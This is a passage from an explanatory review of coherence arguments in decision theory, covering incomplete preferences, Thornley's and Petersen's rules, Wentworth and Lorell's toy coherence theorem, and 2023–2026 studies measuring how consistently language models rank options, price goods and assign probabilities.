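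*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley. It adds that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill in the missing rankings without contradiction. Philosophers still disagree, and *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues for the opposite view.

### A correction for bad luck

Thornley's original policy was too strict. Suppose an agent turns down $40 for a lottery ticket with an even chance of $200, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers $39 for the worthless ticket, the original policy forbids the agent to accept, because $39 is worse than the $40 it turned down. A commenter raised a case of this kind, and Thornley agreed that the policy should apply only if no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

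Taken literally, this correction permits too much. Suppose the collector swaps the egg for the album, hears tomorrow's weather forecast, and is then offered the chance to pay a dollar to swap back. The forecast resolves some uncertainty, so the corrected policy no longer stops the collector from accepting. The policy should still apply unless the news bears on the value of the options. One way to ensure this is to compare whole plans. The plan "swap, then swap back whatever the forecast says" leaves the collector a dollar poorer than keeping the egg, in any weather.

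### Passing up free money

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent that is neither a maximizer nor dominated. He added that agents are dominated "when they forego free money," as well as when somebody pumps money out of them.

This is a good objection to an agent that keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative, as Wentworth's pizza committee does. Suppose such an agent owns the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer the album to the egg, and so misses the dollar. Thornley made this criticism of Wentworth's rule, but his own policy, read literally, doesn't prevent the same mistake, because an agent that keeps the egg hasn't previously turned down anything better.

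Another commenter replied to Yudkowsky that an agent can be unable to rank an apple and a banana and still accept a banana plus $10,000 for its apple. If it refuses smaller amounts, it just has a bid-ask gap, as maximizers often do when they are uncertain about an item's value. This answers the objection that the agent must refuse enormous sums, but small refusals can still add up to a loss.

Suppose the collector needs at least $10 to be sure that swapping the egg for the album, or the album for the egg, is an improvement. Someone offers the album plus $6 for the egg, and then the egg plus $6 for the album. Neither offer reaches $10, but accepting both would leave the collector with the original egg and $12.

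A collector who knows about both offers can have a gap in their preferences and still waste nothing. The possible results are the egg, the album plus $6, and the egg plus $12. The egg plus $12 is better than the egg alone, so a collector who compares all three won't just keep the egg. Either the album plus $6 or the egg plus $12 is acceptable, because the $6 difference between them is too small to settle the choice.

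If the collector knows about only the first offer, they may refuse it and miss the $12. But someone who values the egg at exactly $8 more than the album would also refuse it. That person has complete preferences and no bid-ask gap, and still misses the $12 because they don't know about the second offer.

Unexpected offers do more harm when an agent's preferences aren't transitive. Suppose the pizza buyer prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but can't rank onion against mushroom. Offered either onion or mushroom for free, the buyer takes mushroom, then pays a cent to switch to pineapple and another cent to switch to onion. With foresight, the buyer would see that taking mushroom leads to paying 2 cents for onion, and would take the free onion instead.

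A commenter pointed out that foresight makes this buyer behave strangely. If the onion slice cost a cent at the first choice, the buyer would still take it, since losing a cent now is better than losing 2 cents later. If there were no later offers, the buyer might well take the mushroom instead, so the buyer pays a cent to avoid being offered more trades. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though the buyer never ends up with something worse than another available result. He also said he was now less convinced that we should assume advanced machines will know their trades in advance, and that there may be some reason to expect them to have transitive preferences after all.

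### Comparing whole plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), by Sami Petersen, turns the idea of comparing plans into an exact rule. At each choice, the agent lists the plans it can still follow that no other remaining plan beats. It then removes any that were worse than another plan available earlier and picks freely among the rest. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains.

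The rule handles both problems with the egg. The agent won't swap the egg for the album and then take the egg back minus a dollar, because that plan was worse from the start than keeping the egg. When the second offer is the egg plus a dollar, keeping the egg is worse than making both swaps, so the agent swaps at least once.

Petersen proves that agents that follow this rule are invulnerable if they know what choices they will face. The result also covers chance events, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. If the agent works backward from its later choices, the result holds even without that restriction. In all of these results, the agent's preferences need not be complete or even fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycles with at least one strict preference.

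So an agent can avoid both losing cycles and missed gains without having a single utility function. But it may be hard to tell from the agent's behavior that it lacks one. Suppose an agent can't rank a hockey ticket against an opera ticket, even when one of them comes with an extra dollar. It knows in advance that it will choose first between a hockey ticket and an opera ticket plus $1, and then between a hockey ticket plus $1 and an opera ticket.

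| First choice | Second choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey | Hockey + $1 | Two hockey tickets and $1 |
| Hockey | Opera | One of each and no money |
| Opera + $1 | Hockey + $1 | One of each and $2 |
| Opera + $1 | Opera | Two opera tickets and $1 |

The second plan wastes $2, so the agent avoids it. Each of the other plans fits a single set of prices, so we could describe an agent that follows any of them as a maximizer. An agent that ends up with two hockey tickets acts as if hockey were worth at least $1 more than opera, and one that ends up with two opera tickets acts as if the reverse were true. An agent that takes one of each acts as if the difference were at most $1.

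A commenter on Thornley's essay suggested that any agent that wastes nothing but lacks a single utility function might act as if it had picked a utility function at random before its first choice and followed it to the end. Such an agent would prefer one option to another only if every function it could have picked ranked that option higher. Thornley thought this sounded right and roughly matched a known theorem.

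The die fits every undominated plan only if the agent can also choose plans at random or its option set is already convex, for the same reason that supporting weights need a convex option set. Suppose an agent cannot choose at random and its plans score (10,0), (4,4) and (0,10) on its two aims. It can take the middle plan without waste, but no weighting of the aims ranks that plan first.

### One set of choices or several

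The die stops working if the agent faces a set of choices it hadn't anticipated. In an example of Petersen's, adapted here to tickets, the agent chooses among a hockey ticket, a hockey ticket plus $1, and an opera ticket. It never takes the plain hockey ticket, but it might take either of the others. An observer could explain this by assuming that the agent values hockey plus $1 and opera equally. The agent then chooses among hockey plus $1, opera, and opera plus $1. The observer will predict opera plus $1, because that beats opera and so must also beat hockey plus $1. But the agent may take hockey plus $1, because it had no preference between that and opera, and adding a dollar to the opera ticket doesn't create one.

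How much freedom the agent keeps therefore depends on what it foresees. If it had considered that the second set of choices might come up, its original plan would have included them. For an agent that thinks far ahead, most of its life may be a single series of choices.

Agents that rely on memory instead of planning can lose their freedom more gradually. Under Thornley's policy, a collector who has chosen the egg over the album must from then on choose the egg over the album minus a dollar, but may still be unable to rank the egg against the album plus a dollar. Thornley accepts that after enough varied choices the agent will have to act as if its preferences were complete, but says this might take a very long time or never happen.

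### Contracts that close the gap

Soares mainly disagreed with Wentworth about whether a group of capable agents would leave such gaps open. He first pointed out that a market can have preferences about who gets what, not only about totals. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) makes a related point about single agents, whose utility functions can cover more than the resources they own.

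Wentworth replied that the market can still pass up gains. Suppose Alice vetoes a trade that would take 1 pepper from her and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and Bob vetoes a trade that would take 2 mushrooms from him and give Alice 3 peppers. If they accepted both trades, Alice would have 2 more peppers and Bob would have what he started with. Soares answered that they would accept both and Alice would give Bob one of the extra peppers, so each would gain one.

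Alice and Bob might also benefit from agreeing in advance. Suppose there is an even chance that the market will get an offer that gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and that otherwise it will get the reverse. Even if they can't pay each other afterward, both gain on average by promising to accept whichever offer comes. The promise has to be binding, since the person who loses the dollar would rather veto the trade.

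The same reasoning applies to a single agent. Suppose a coin toss decides whether our collector gets the egg or the album, and someone then offers to swap it for the other item plus $6. A collector who plans to accept has the same even chance of ending up with the egg or the album as one who plans to refuse, and also gets $6. If only the chances of the final results matter, planning to refuse therefore wastes $6, even though each refusal looks harmless because the offer is within the collector's $10 gap.

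Each remaining plan fits some fixed difference in value between the egg and the album. Always ending up with the egg makes sense if it is worth at least $6 more than the album, and always ending up with the album makes sense if the album is worth at least $6 more than the egg. Swapping either one for the other makes sense if the difference is at most $6. If the collector expects equally likely offers in both directions at every possible price, any undominated plan made before the first offer must use nearly the same price for buying and selling.

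Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences follow dominated strategies. Petersen replied that they had assumed the agent looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has by default. His own rule avoids this waste, and it would make the collector swap in at least one of the two cases.

Wentworth then objected that Petersen's rule only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan, because afterward it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen emphasizes that several plans were acceptable when the agent chose, so it had no reason to spend anything to get one rather than another. Thornley needs this property for his proposal to use such agents as machines that allow people to shut them down. Once the agent has chosen a plan, a single utility function will often predict its behavior well enough, so someone who wants only that prediction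 can reasonably side with Wentworth.

Petersen also tried to show that some gaps in an agent's preferences remain even when it discovers choices it had never considered. He considers options that can be divided into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. If no chance events intervene, the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes.

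Money makes this division difficult. The collector can compare the egg with the egg plus $10,000, and presumably prefers the latter to the album. If comparable options must be in the same class, the egg and the album belong together, although the collector can't rank them. Petersen's guarantee applies only if no amount of money would settle the choice. But then the collector would refuse $10,000 to swap, the behavior that the answer to Yudkowsky was supposed to rule out. An agent with an ordinary, finite bid-ask gap can still avoid waste by following Petersen's rule, but the result doesn't guarantee that the gap will last.

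A gap might also close without any trading. One commenter expected an advanced AI that couldn't rank the egg and the album to spend time working out which was more valuable. Another thought that a capable system might leave many options unranked because ranking them all would take too much computation. Current training methods may also hide gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers collecting human preferences to train AI systems generally make people choose between two options and don't let them say that the two can't be compared. In such data, an arbitrary choice between the egg and the album looks the same as a real preference or a mistake.

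## Replacing resources with distant outcomes, 2024

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, published in August 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell consider whether an agent's choices make sense as a way of reaching some final state of the world. Their theorem does not involve money, trades or waste.

The theorem assumes a deterministic world, in which the current state and the agent's action fix the next state. The agent always knows what state it is in. Its policy can depend on the time as well as the state, but it has no memory apart from what the state contains. Only the state at a fixed final time has any value, and nothing along the way counts. The theorem is that some policies are not optimal for any such values, unless all final states are worth the same. (It has to make that exception, because every policy is optimal if nothing matters.)

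Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. Since it could have gone anywhere, the state it starts in must be at least as good as every other. This is true whichever state it starts in, so all states are worth the same. Traders can't exploit this agent, just as they can't exploit the agent that refuses every trade, but its policy doesn't move it toward any particular final state.

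### Working backward from the end

To prove the general result, Wentworth and Lorell start with the values of the final states and work backward. Just before the end, a state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can reach from it. A step earlier, a state is worth as much as the best of those, and so on:

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t+1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

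A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a state with the highest V within reach.

For example, suppose a robot in a building has at most two moves left:

| Position | Where the robot can go | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby | East or west corridor | East corridor |
| Garage | East or west corridor | West corridor |
| East corridor | Library or kitchen | Library |
| West corridor | Gym or kitchen | Gym |
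| South corridor | Gym or kitchen | Kitchen |

If the library is worth 5, the kitchen 3 and the gym 1, then the east corridor is worth 5 and the other two are worth 3 each. The robot should therefore go east from both the lobby and the garage. It doesn't, so we need to check whether other values would make its policy optimal.

The robot chooses east over west from the lobby and west over east from the garage, so the two corridors must be equally good. The east corridor leads it to the library and the west corridor leads it to the gym, so those two rooms must be worth the same. This is an inconsistent revealed preference between final states, because the robot could reach either room from two positions and ends up in a different room from each. Its choices in the west and south corridors show the same inconsistency between the gym and the kitchen, so all three rooms must be worth the same.

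If the robot had no south corridor, we could give the library and the gym a value of 1 and the kitchen a value of 0, and its policy would be optimal. In general, when the equalities leave at least two groups of final states, we can rank the groups so that the policy never picks a lower one over a higher one.

That last step fails if the choices go around in a circle. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, April 2024) describes an agent that swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie, though each time it could have kept what it had. The agent faces each pair of foods only once, so no pair is inconsistent by itself. But together the swaps imply that the carrot is worth at least as much as the cookie, the pizza at least as much as the carrot, and the cookie at least as much as the pizza, so all three are worth the same. Wentworth and Lorell state that the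 policies they rule out are exactly those whose inconsistent preferences link all the final states, which is correct only if circles of three or more states also count as inconsistent.

The backward calculation also suggests a way to check an agent that stores a value for each state. In an example from *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99 and is scored only on the final number. From 23, the player can move to 22, 25 or 70, or stay. The value stored for 23 on turn 5 should equal the highest value stored for those four numbers on turn 6. This must be true whatever the final numbers are worth, so an observer can check it without knowing the player's goal.

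An agent whose values fail the check can still maximize a utility function over final states, although Wentworth infers that it doesn't. If we added 10 to every value stored for turn 6, the values would fail the check, but the player would make all the same choices. The August theorem avoids this problem because it concerns only choices.

### How much the theorem rules out

If a policy's last move never leads to a particular final state, we can give that state a value of 0 and all the others a value of 1. Every last move then scores 1, whatever the agent did earlier, so the policy is optimal. The theorem can therefore rule out a policy only if its last move leads to each final state from at least one position.

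Suppose there are n states and the agent can get from any of them to any other in one step. There are nⁿ possible policies for the last move. The theorem rules out only the ones that send the n states to n different final states:

| Number of states | Policies for the last move | Ruled out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 3,628,800 | 0.04% |

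Earlier moves make no difference here, because the best final state is always within reach. With ten states, an agent could choose its moves from a table of random digits, and as long as its last move never took it to state 7, it would count as a maximizer, because it would be maximizing its chance of not ending up in that state.

When every state is within reach, the number of policies the theorem allows depends heavily on how we treat ties. If ties are harmless, it allows almost any policy. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* also considers a stricter rule, under which an agent must choose at random between equally good options, so an agent that never randomizes can't have any ties. With one move left, such an agent must go to the same final state from everywhere, and only 10 of the 10 billion policies do that. With two moves left, every first move is equally good, so the stricter rule excludes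 every agent that doesn't randomize.

Wentworth and Lorell add that the theorem extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. If such an agent chooses inconsistently between two states, their values must be close but need not be equal. How much this tells us depends on how far ahead the agent is acting. For example, a robot might stand on one of 100 squares in a row, each worth 1 more than the one before, and never move, though it can move one square at a time. With one move left, it loses at most 1 by staying put. With 99 moves left, it loses 99 by staying on the worst square. The same habit can matter little over one step and a lot over many, which fits their view that coherence is mainly about long-range goals.

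### Uncertainty, memory and starting points

The authors call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They think that adding some chance to the moves would be easy, but that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof." The proof gives each state a single value at each time, but if the robot is looking for somebody, its best move from the lobby might depend on whether it last heard a voice from the library or the gym. The robot might also benefit from leaving itself a note, which has value only as information. A full theorem would also have to derive the agent's probabilities along with its values.

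Reinforcement learning usually makes the similar Markov assumption, that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) question whether reward maximization should come first when this assumption fails, and propose a different principle.

The lack of memory also matters for agents with incomplete preferences. The collector who can't rank the egg and the album might keep whichever they have. The theorem treats this as an inconsistent revealed preference, so the two must have the same value. Wentworth and Lorell accept this because they take coherence to be about revealed preferences, whatever other preferences an agent has. But an agent following Thornley's policy avoids waste by remembering what it has turned down. To apply the theorem to that agent, we have to include its memory in the state.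 "The album, after giving up the egg" is then a different state from "the album," so choices that looked inconsistent may be consistent.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that the theorem rules out nothing if the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths ever meet. Wentworth agreed. Even when paths meet, a single run can't reveal an inconsistency, because we can always give the highest value to the state it ends in. To find one, an observer has to know what the agent would do from other starting points.

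Language models are hard to test for this kind of coherence. Researchers often treat the text so far as the state and each new token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. There is then only one path from a text to any longer text that continues it. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* concluded that every language model is coherent by this standard, and found that unsatisfying. Defining states by the text's effects in the world might allow a real test, but somebody would have to choose how to describe those effects.

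### Why Wentworth moved away from resources

Another commenter thought that people kept switching between two claims. One is that an agent fits some utility function, which the theorems show but which is harmless because everything does. The other is that an agent maximizes something people recognize, such as money or energy, which sounds dangerous. The commenter asked why a superintelligence would do that.

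Wentworth answered that this way of restricting the claim probably came from his own earlier work, which used money as a measuring stick. He still thought it was easy to argue that future systems would use familiar resources efficiently, because developers care about those resources, can easily measure how much a system uses, and will design and train systems accordingly. This argument is a forecast about developers and doesn't depend on money pumps. It also avoids the circularity of assuming a maximizer in order to show that a machine will seek energy.

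The commenter granted that training would give an AI preferences about such resources, but saw "a huge step" from there to maximizing them. For example, a company might train a program to choose delivery routes that use less fuel when the time is the same, and less time when the fuel is the same. The program could learn both preferences perfectly without having a fixed exchange rate between fuel and time, and neither would give it a reason to stockpile fuel. The commenter suspected that the disagreement was partly about whether a superintelligence would fill in missing tradeoffs like this one by itself.

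By then, though, Wentworth had spent about a year moving away from the resource version. He now says that the utility functions that fit most systems mainly concern details close to the system in time and space. But a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it were maximizing a utility function over things far away.

This idea goes back to Wentworth's essay *Optimization at a Distance* (2022). If we let a rock's behavior count as its goal, the rock achieves it perfectly. Wentworth therefore counted only optimization of things separated from the agent by many steps of cause and effect, as when somebody plans a party weeks ahead. A reader objected that bacteria respond to chemicals right next to them. Wentworth replied that a bacterium is optimizing its own future state, which is far away in time. Another reader asked about an agent that cares only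 about things close by, and Wentworth said he probably wouldn't care about such an agent. Counting only distant goals is a sensible way to decide which machines to worry about, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must have them.

Even an agent with distant goals may not maximize over final states. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* described Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act with honor. Suppose Bob works for years to pay off his debt when he has an honest job, but stays in debt when his only way out is fraud. He could end up in debt or out of it in both situations, and he chooses differently. If those are the only two final states, the theorem implies that they are worth the same to him, although he has spent years trying to reach one of them. If the final state also includes whether he committed fraud, his choices fit a ranking with getting out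 of debt honestly first, staying in debt second, and getting out of debt by fraud last.

A powerful AI might not stay like Bob. *Foom and Doom 2* discusses an argument that an AI with mixed preferences would, by reflecting on them, come to care only about outcomes. The toy theorem doesn't establish this further claim about how such an AI would change.

### Choosing what counts as an outcome

The commenter who had asked about resources thought that distance wouldn't help unless we first chose which features of the future to count. Wentworth disagreed, saying that the theorem needs only a notion of time and space, a much weaker assumption than a notion of resources.

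He is right that the theorem doesn't mention resources, but we still have to decide how to describe the final state. If the final state is just the topping, the theorem rules out the pizza buyer who pays a cent for a circular swap every turn. If it also includes the buyer's money, paying for the swaps is optimal for somebody who wants to end up with as little money as possible, so to rule it out we again have to assume that more money is better.

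We can make almost any policy count as coherent by including enough history in the state. In an example from the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an agent goes to Prize Room A if it enters by the front door and to Prize Room B if it enters by the side door, though both doors lead to both rooms. This is inconsistent unless the rooms are worth the same. But if "Room A from the front door" and "Room A from the side door" are different states, and the agent gets a bonus of 3 for going straight ahead, its policy is optimal. Wentworth confirmed this. He had told the same commenter that agents could also care about some intermediate times, but that the theorem is informative only where there is plenty of "empty space" in between, with no rewards.

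Byrnes considered whether the real world erases history as the theorem requires. In principle, the laws of physics preserve all information, so wanting never to use one's pinky finger is equivalent to wanting something extremely complicated about the speeds of air molecules on January 1, 2050. He called this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same endpoint. An agent that cares what a history ledger will contain in 2050 can do whatever it likes for 25 years and then alter the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, he would say that the agent really cares about how it behaves along the way.

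Wentworth added that an agent can't observe every molecule, so working at that level of detail would require a version of the theorem that handles uncertainty, which doesn't exist yet. For now, the theorem only works with a description coarse enough that different histories can end in the same state. But a description that leaves out Bob's fraud also leaves out something he cares about. So even though using distant outcomes means we no longer have to choose a resource, we still have to choose how to describe those outcomes.

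One possible answer is that some descriptions are simpler than others. The same commenter had argued that any system optimizes the distant future if we choose a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the system brings about. Another person replied that such codes would usually be far too complicated for any physical system to use. The commenter doubted this, and pointed out that even two fairly simple codes can rank possibilities very differently. Simplicity may be a good guide to which goals to expect, but it has to be added to the theorem.

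Wentworth later left the matter open. In a 2025 exchange under *What do people mean when they say that something will become more*, he said he usually thinks of long-range goals as distant in both space and time, but the toy theorem covers only time. Asked for a definition that included space, he pointed to the mental picture in his 2022 essay. Also in 2025, another reader suggested that an agent's inconsistencies might appear physically as backtracking and waste heat, which would bring the idea back to a resource. Wentworth liked the suggestion and thought the area was ready for someone to find more realistic theorems.

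Wentworth's group now works mostly on natural abstraction, according to *The Plan* (2025). This is the idea that the world's structure makes some summaries better than others. In a box of gas, for example, collisions soon wipe out all the information an observer could use to predict the gas, except its energy, volume and number of molecules. If other systems have summaries like this, those summaries might describe distant outcomes without anyone having to pick the description by hand. The group has some mathematics for deciding what information such a summary must contain, but doesn't yet know in general how to represent it or what laws it follows.

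## How consistently AI models price and trade, 2023 to 2026

Language models will answer thousands of questions about what they would buy, choose or bet, and some now run real shops, so researchers can give them the tests that economists have given shoppers. Most studies look for cycles of trades that would leave a model with less than it started with, and few test whether it takes gains that require giving up nothing or keeps the same exchange rates each time it trades.

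### Spending a budget

In 2023 Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide a series of budgets between two goods as prices changed. The choices covered food, risk, time and sharing with others. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) reports that the model's average consistency score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in similar experiments.

The score, called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how much slack we must allow a buyer before their purchases satisfy the generalized axiom in Afriat's theorem. Lanier and colleagues' consumer, who twice paid $5 for a bundle when the other one cost $4, scores 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we treat a bundle as affordable only when it costs at most 80% of what the consumer spent. A score of 0.997 means that ignoring price differences of 0.3% is enough to satisfy the axiom. The index can equal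 1 even when the axiom fails, if the failure depends on two bundles costing exactly the same. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids this problem.

GPT-3.5 ranked bundles very consistently, but the test was fairly easy. With two goods, a longer cycle can occur only if some pair of purchases already conflicts. Andrews suggests that tests with more goods and more budgets would be more demanding, and they cost little to run on a machine. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model has stable money prices, since the candle shopper would also get one.

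Results also depend on how researchers set up the task. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its purchases much less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that assigned occupations changed models' preferences but not their rationality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

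### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented the options in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies around an average:

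P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much it varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0, and both have a σ of 0.7, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. But the models had to answer "A" or "B," so they couldn't indicate when they were unable to rank two outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

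To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve for each good, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity. Suppose a is 1 for two goods and b is 2.3 higher for the second. Any quantity of the second good is then worth about 10 times that quantity of the first. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as 10 in the United States.

If the two curves have different values of a, the exchange rate between the goods isn't constant. With utilities of ln(N) and 2 ln(N), 10 units of the second good match 100 of the first, but 100 units match 10,000. More importantly, the models were comparing descriptions of the world. They didn't own anything or trade one good for another.

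Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models perform the tasks they chose, which made the choices more real. In one experiment, models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. The gap was larger in more capable models, and among those that always reason before answering, this was partly because they chose longer creative tasks.

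Wang and colleagues measured effort in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. Models that simply wanted to save tokens would choose the shorter version whatever the task, and these models did not. Tokens therefore don't seem to be monotone for them, so token use is a poor measure of what the models want, even though the people paying for tokens would usually prefer to use fewer.

### Changing the order, the options or the task

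*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had 12 models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Every model got a perfect score for preferring an investment with a higher return and lower risk. On a measure of transitivity, where 1 is perfect, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the others between 0.957 and 1.

But when the two investments were identical, most models strongly favored one of the labels. Adding a third, clearly worse investment also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Buchanan and Foster point out that the label bias costs nothing when the options are identical. A similar bias could cost a model money when the options are only close in value. Suppose a model has the egg, is nearly indifferent between it and the album, and tends to pick whichever option is listed first. A trader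 could list the album first to get the model to swap, then offer the egg back for a dollar and list that option first to get it to swap again.

This would work only if the bias outweighed a dollar and the model didn't remember giving up the egg. Averaging over both orders removes the bias from a consistency score but not from the model, so the trader could still exploit it.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found extend to slightly different options. They added three worse versions and three better ones to each of 100 original outcomes, making seven-step scales. They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers step 5 to step 4 should choose step 5 over a given statement at least as often as it chooses step 4 over that statement.

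When models compared the ladder's steps directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. But when they chose between each step and a given rival, the share of choices that went to the ladder rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of cases, on average across 16 model configurations.

That figure doesn't measure how often a trader could profit. A dip from 95% to 90% fails the test, although the model clearly prefers both steps to the rival. A dip from 60% to 40% is more serious because the model then tends to prefer step 4 to the rival, the rival to step 5, and step 5 to step 4. A model can also pass without responding to the ladder, by always choosing the ladder statement or always choosing the rival. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its curves were notably flat.

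The rate at which a model trades one outcome for another also depends on its task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the fitted exchange rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The value of a human life relative to a large sum of money varied by a factor of about 1.9.

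If these rates governed real trades, someone could profit by buying from a model while it wrote an essay and selling back to it while it wrote a Reddit post. But the Reddit post may reflect the model's prediction of what its user wants the post to say. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate that from a change in the model's own preferences, so the different rates don't necessarily show that its preferences are circular.

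Even within one kind of task, a model's choices often don't fit a single ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral choices that differed in severity and in the order of the options. A single ranking of moral principles fit the choices in 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set. GPT-5.2's choices fit a single ranking in 10 of the 12 sets, the most of any model.

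### Betting against a model

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges, using 100 combinations of a stock and a date. They measured inconsistency as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked.

In one case, a model gave one range a probability of 40%, the next range 38.33%, and the two ranges together 81.67%, although the separate probabilities add up to only 78.33%. A bettor could buy a ticket on each separate range from the model for a total of 78.33 cents, and sell it a ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents. Each ticket pays $1 if the stock lands in its range, so the payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps about 3.3 cents. Across the three tickets, that is about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

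The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to a question could increase a model's inconsistency tenfold. Accuracy varied far less between models, though more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

The guaranteed profit also determines how large a bid-ask gap would protect the model. Andrews and Sarkar show that if we make the probabilities consistent while keeping the largest single adjustment as small as possible, that adjustment equals the guaranteed profit per dollar. If the model charged that much more than its stated price when selling and paid that much less when buying, no set of bets could guarantee the bettor a profit. In the example, the bettor would then pay 80.56 cents for the two separate tickets and receive the same amount for the combined one. GPT-OSS-120B would need only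 a small margin on a typical day, but Mistral Small would have to turn down many good bets to be safe.

Nobody could place these bets. Each question also went to the model in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. This is realistic for a chatbot, but it means the model could not avoid losses by remembering its earlier answers, which is how Thornley's collector avoids losing a dollar.

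Other work also infers possible losses from inconsistent answers. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) argued that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it didn't recognize when two statements were logically equivalent. Andrews cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who observe that language models' inconsistent probabilities and circular preferences leave them open to Dutch books and money pumps. Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use a model's circular preferences to drain money from the person it acts for.

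A more convincing test would give an agent a bank balance to protect, a record of its past trades, and a trader who makes repeated offers. An agent that answers inconsistently in separate sessions might still notice its balance falling and stop trading.

A bet also reflects both beliefs and values, as with the farmer's drought ticket. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two by asking a model for its beliefs and then estimating its utilities from its choices. The models they studied fell short of maximizing expected utility.

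### Whether more capable models are more consistent

Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became much rarer as models grew. Wang and colleagues found the same trend when models chose which questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. When they left out six models that strongly favored options in one position, the correlation weakened only to −0.60, but a rank-based measure was no longer statistically significant. For a set of job tasks, leaving out the biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Part of the trend may therefore arise because weaker models more often favor an option for its position. Wang and colleagues reply that cycles are incoherent whatever causes them, which is fair if the question is whether somebody could exploit the model.

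Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size on their ladders. Letting a model reason before it answered usually helped more:

| Model | Ladder curves without a dip, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

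The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, but reasoning made GLM-4.5 worse. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Andrews, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) likewise found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but models that reasoned more complied far better.

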